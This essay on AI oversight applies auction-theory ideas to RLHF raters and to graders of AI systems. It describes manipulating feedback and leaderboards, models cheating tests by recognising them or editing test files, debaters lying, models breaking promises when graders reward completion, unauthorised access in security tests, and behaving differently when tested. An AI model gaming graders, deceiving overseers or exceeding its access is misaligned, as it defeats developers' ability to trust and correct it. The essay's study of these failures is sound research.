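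A median doesn't achieve this even with honest workers. If one of three workers is always right and the other two are each wrong 30 per cent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong in 9 per cent of rounds however long the process runs. But the new method works only for questions whose answers someone can eventually check, which excludes most questions of taste or values.

Peer prediction doesn't need such checks, because it scores raters by how their answers correlate with other raters' answers. In the usual versions, truthful answers earn the highest average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that this may not be enough when pay isn't proportional to the score. Suppose a truthful answer always scores 6, while a lie scores 10 or 0 with equal probability. The truthful answer has the higher average, but if the platform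 pays a bonus only for scores above 8, only a liar can earn it. Zhang and colleagues designed a mechanism for yes-or-no judgments in which telling the truth remains the best strategy under a wide range of pay schemes. Neither approach necessarily stops a rater who cares more about steering the model than about her pay.

### Steering a model with honest answers

Even if no rater lies, whoever assigns the tasks can influence the result. Suppose Alice tends to rate health answers as unsafe and Bob tends to rate political answers as unsafe. Giving Alice the health answers and Bob the political ones will produce more "unsafe" ratings than doing the reverse. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, tested this with recorded human ratings. They used each rater's past ratings to choose that rater's new tasks, while keeping individual workloads, the number of raters per item and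 any demographic quotas the same.

In one test, 104 people each rated three chatbot answers. The trained model flagged 63 percentage points more of the new answers as unsafe than with assignments that ignored past ratings. In three other tests on chatbot safety, the increase was only 5 to 9 points, and one of those increases could have been due to chance. With ratings of road hazards in videos, Liu and colleagues could push the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. When they fixed some of the assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings, the gap between the raised and lowered scores narrowed.

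*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulates a similar manipulation of LMArena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. The attacker adds votes only on prompts in the language where a chosen model does best. The added votes are copies of real ones, so none has to be false. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent either manipulation, because it protects only against false reports.

Open feedback systems are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one ordinary user, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could lastingly change a model's behaviour for everyone.

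### Whether a rater's regret can be computed

An and Du treat auctions, voting and RLHF as a single problem of learning a rule from the reports of people with conflicting interests. They list similar open problems for auctions and RLHF, including how to certify a trained system's properties and how to stop participants from manipulating its training data. The definition of regret carries over easily. A rater's regret is the most she could gain, by her own standards, if she changed her comparisons and the developers trained the model again. Measuring it is much harder than in an auction:

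| | Learned auction | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Bids | Comparisons of answers |
| Truthful report | The bidder's values | The rater's preferences, if they are stable |
| Gain from a lie | Value minus payment | How much better she likes the new policy |
| Cost of trying one lie | One pass through the network | A new training run |

If each step required an hour of fine-tuning, the two million steps of RegretNet's standard test would take more than 200 years for one rater. An and Du also repeat a warning by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that the answers, unlike the candidates in an election, aren't fixed, because the model changes as developers collect feedback. A lie can therefore also affect which answers raters see later.

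The tester also has to know how much the rater values each policy. In an auction test, the tester draws the bidder's values herself. In RLHF, she could fit a reward model to the rater's comparisons, but if the rater lied, the model would reflect those lies instead of the rater's true preferences. Advertising platforms face the same difficulty when they treat logged bids as true values.

Some raters may have no stable preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining truth as answering at random according to one's true weights, but this still assumes that such weights exist.

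How well strategyproofness fits also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority over what the model should do. Strategyproofness fits the third role best, because those raters have a legitimate stake in the outcome. For a contractor who applies a company's guidelines, it is more useful to ask whether she applies them accurately.

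A tester can still simulate raters, choose their rewards, and try out lies for them, as Sun and colleagues did with a few kinds of lie. As in auctions, this gives only a lower bound on regret. Upper bounds must come from the way the system combines reports, such as a median or a payment rule, and they hold only if the assumptions about raters' preferences are true.

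## Oversight schemes in which an AI system is the participant

In RLHF, the language model is a participant alongside people, because it submits the answers that the reward model scores. In other training runs, automatic tests or human checkers score the answers. The grader, meaning whatever gives the score, acts as the mechanism, and the AI system is the participant. If some answers score well without doing what the developers asked for, the system can gain by giving them, much as a bidder can gain from a false bid.

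The definition of regret carries over as follows. On a given task, an AI system's regret is

The most an AI system can gain in average score by not doing the task as intended is the highest average score of any answer it could give, minus the highest average score of any such answer that does the task as intended.

Suppose a grader runs ten tests on a program and scores it by the share it passes. An AI system can write an honest program that passes seven tests, or a cheating program that recognises the tests and prints the expected results. The system's regret, the score it gives up by being honest, is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the grader detects the cheating program 20 per cent of the time and gives it zero, that program earns 0.8 on average and regret falls to 0.1. If the grader detects it 30 per cent of the time, regret is zero.

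*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) likens a reward that omits part of what the designers want to a contract that can't cover every situation. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems what they want, as long as developers don't notice them acting dangerously. The regret formula above is based on an analogy with auctions, not on either of these works, and theorems about auctions don't automatically apply to it.

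As Redwood Research's proposal shows, developers would have to guess two quantities to set a payment rule for AI systems, whereas an auction computes its payments from the bids. The quantities are g, the value of misbehaving to the system, and d, the probability that developers catch misbehaviour. If the payment is worth s to the system, behaving safely is optimal only if d·s ≥ g. With g = 1 and d = 1/4, the payment has to be worth at least 4.

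### Where the comparison breaks down

A bidder's type is a list of numbers in a known range, so a certificate can cover every type. An AI system's type would have to include everything it knows and can do, and nobody has listed the possibilities. The type matters because the same grader can be truthful for one system and not for another. In the programming example, a system that can honestly pass all ten tests gains nothing from the trick.

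Auction theory also assumes that a bidder maximises value minus payment. The formula for an AI system's regret assumes that the system maximises its score, which may be wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. For example, a system that aimed to be chosen for release might accept a lower score on one task to look trustworthy. Motives may also change. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, studies how an agent's goals can shift gradually during long periods of unsupervised work.

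Training an AI system also changes the participant. When RegretNet's training finds a profitable lie, it adjusts the auction to make that lie less profitable. Reinforcement learning usually leaves the grader unchanged and adjusts the AI system, so an answer that fools the grader makes similar answers more likely. Developers may also be able to influence the system's motives, whereas a seller has no comparable way to choose what bidders want. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests steering flawed training towards a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking.

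Finally, there are far too many possible answers to search. The grid of bids for ten items had 10³⁰ points, but an answer of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. A tester can still look for answers that fool a fixed grader, and each one she finds gives a lower bound on regret. In an auction, she can use simple arithmetic to check whether a lie was profitable, but here she needs a better judge than the grader she is testing to decide whether a high-scoring answer really does the task.

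### When honest argument wins

Debate is an oversight scheme designed for a judge who knows less than the systems she is judging. In *AI Safety via Debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other and rewarding the one the judge declares the winner. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks only one system's argument can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

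For example, two debaters might disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, where the judge can check any one step but not all of them. Each debater states what the calculation has produced at the halfway point. If they agree, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. After about 20 such halvings, they agree on the input to a single step but not on its output. The judge checks that step, and the honest debater wins.

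The argument depends on the judge getting the last step right. A low average error rate isn't enough, because a liar can choose where to put the false step. If there is one step in a thousand that the judge always misjudges, a liar who knows which one can keep every earlier claim true and win at that step.

The honest debater also has to know the correct result at each halfway point. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest argument has so many parts that neither debater can locate the error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the computing power the honest debater needs. In its versions of debate, the honest debater can win with a manageable amount, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. These versions still assume that the question breaks into steps a judge can check.

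Even with a reliable judge, honesty is not always a debater's best strategy against every opponent. Suppose each debater first picks an answer, a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and both score 1/2 if they agree. If the opponent picks the true answer and has probability q of defending it successfully, agreeing scores 1/2 and lying scores 1 − q on average. Lying is therefore the better strategy whenever q is below 1/2. Truthful debate is an equilibrium between strong debaters, but it is not strategyproof, and training against a weak opponent can reward lying.

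Experiments with language models have given debate some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that language models judged more accurately when the debaters had been trained by self-play. Training a single model to persuade the judge, with no opponent, did not produce this improvement.

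*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found a more limited benefit from debate. Debate did better than a lone persuader on every task. It also did better than letting the judge answer unaided when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but results were mixed otherwise.

These averages don't establish that honesty is the better strategy on every question. An accuracy of 76 per cent could mean 90 per cent on four-fifths of the questions and 20 per cent on the rest. On that last fifth, a debater that lied against a truthful rival would win 80 per cent of the time, so its expected score would be 0.3 higher than if it agreed.

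### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues a high score and one that tries to do the task behave identically as long as the grader rewards doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. It counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

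The researchers taught the model the grader's preferences by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI system acting on it. If the prompt had stated the preferences instead, the model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

Documents about one party alone gave misleading results. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for example, learned that EU law favours a coding style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style f and users want the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers in style f, the gap is

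R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The styles are trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither is a better way to do the task.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It worked for the models trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. But the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

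They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints more strongly favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some others.

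A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Promises broken when the grader rewards completing the task | Gap |
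|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 87 per cent doesn't mean that the documents taught it to lie. The 9 per cent is more informative, because the model mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that the company's leadership wanted the task done.

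Training that rewards cheating also increased the gap. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On one coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for a version of Kimi K2.5.

The method resembles an advertiser's bid-perturbation test more than a misreport search. It compares behaviour under different conditions, and its estimate can be too high as well as too low. For example, documents about the grader may be more convincing than those about users, which would inflate the gap. Højmark and colleagues argue that this difference can't explain a change between checkpoints. A gap near zero is weak evidence of good motives, because a model may fail to recall the documents during a task. The researchers had to revise their method extensively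 to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only reflect a poor set-up. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

### Counting cheating

A simpler measurement is the cheating rate, which is how often models cheat when given tasks that allow it. Regret, by contrast, is how much a system could gain by cheating. The rate can be low because a model passes up large gains or because the scenarios offer little to gain. It also depends on which scenarios the testers chose. If a model always cheats in 5 per cent of all scenarios and never in the rest, a random sample of 25 has a 28 per cent chance of including no scenarios in which the model cheats, however many times the testers run each one.

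Even within the chosen scenarios, testers can miss cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute had a language model review each run and describes the resulting figures as lower-bound estimates. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat its review tool reported, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

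A confirmed cheat resembles a profitable lie found by a misreport search, because anyone with the transcript can check it. If the reviewers make no false accusations, the number of confirmed cheats is a lower bound on the number of cheats in the runs they reviewed. It doesn't bound the rate of cheating in other runs, which may involve different tasks.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in 2026, shows how a search can miss rare events. The company looked for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth was later found in a set of relevant transcripts that the search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and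 no others as severe.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of its Mythos 5.2 model found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The company said little about how this had changed the model's behaviour. A tester who tests a learned auction with false bids doesn't face this problem, because she chooses the bids herself and the network responds to a bid the same way in a test as in a real sale.

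OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Adversarial auditing, a deliberate search for failures, is the closest to a misreport search. Both can prove that a problem exists but not that none remains.

A clean result is more reassuring when the test was more likely to find a problem if there was one. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a serious hidden flaw. If the tests would catch such a flaw 99 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent. If they would catch it only half the time, the chance is still about 5 per cent.

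Developers rarely know that detection rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from the company's own alignment tests, that serious unknown misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than expected.

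The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers working this way can look for gaps in the company's argument, but they don't independently search for misbehaviour that the company's tests missed. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions.

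### What could be certified

A certificate for a grader would be a proof that no answer scores above some level unless it does the task, which would first require a precise statement of the task. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't usually make claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute. She adds that a good result on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. The integer programs that certify small auction networks do not remove the need for a precise statement of the task, and they are far from handling graders that read long texts.

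Automatic proof checking allows a guarantee to be certified. Suppose an AI system receives a score of 1 if a proof assistant such as Lean accepts its proof of a given theorem, and 0 otherwise. If the checker is sound and the system can't tamper with it or add assumptions, every answer that scores 1 is a valid proof. This holds regardless of the system's motives or how many answers it could give, because the checker examines only the proof.

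The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what the developers meant. Suppose they ask for a sorting program, with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet this requirement. The developers must also require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

Some scoring rules also come with a proof. Suppose an AI system predicts whether an event will happen and reports a probability q. Afterwards it receives a score of 1 − (q − x)², where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. If the system's true estimate is p, its expected score is

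1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest at q = p. Honest reporting is therefore best for every possible p, and a false report lowers the expected score by exactly (q − p)². With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.79, while reporting certainty that the event will happen has an expected score of 0.70.

This proof assumes that the system maximises its expected score and can't influence the event. If the system predicts whether a server will fail and can also make it fail, the proof no longer applies. An honest estimate of 0.5 earns 0.75, but a system that causes the failure and predicts it with certainty earns 1.

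Most useful tasks have parts that no proof or scoring rule covers, but developers can limit how much those parts count. Suppose a proof checker gives 0.9 for a correct proof and a human reader can add up to 0.1 for clarity. An incorrect proof then scores at most 0.1, and flattering the reader can never add more than 0.1. This bound holds as long as the checker is sound and the reader's share is capped, so developers can verify it without searching for ways to fool her.
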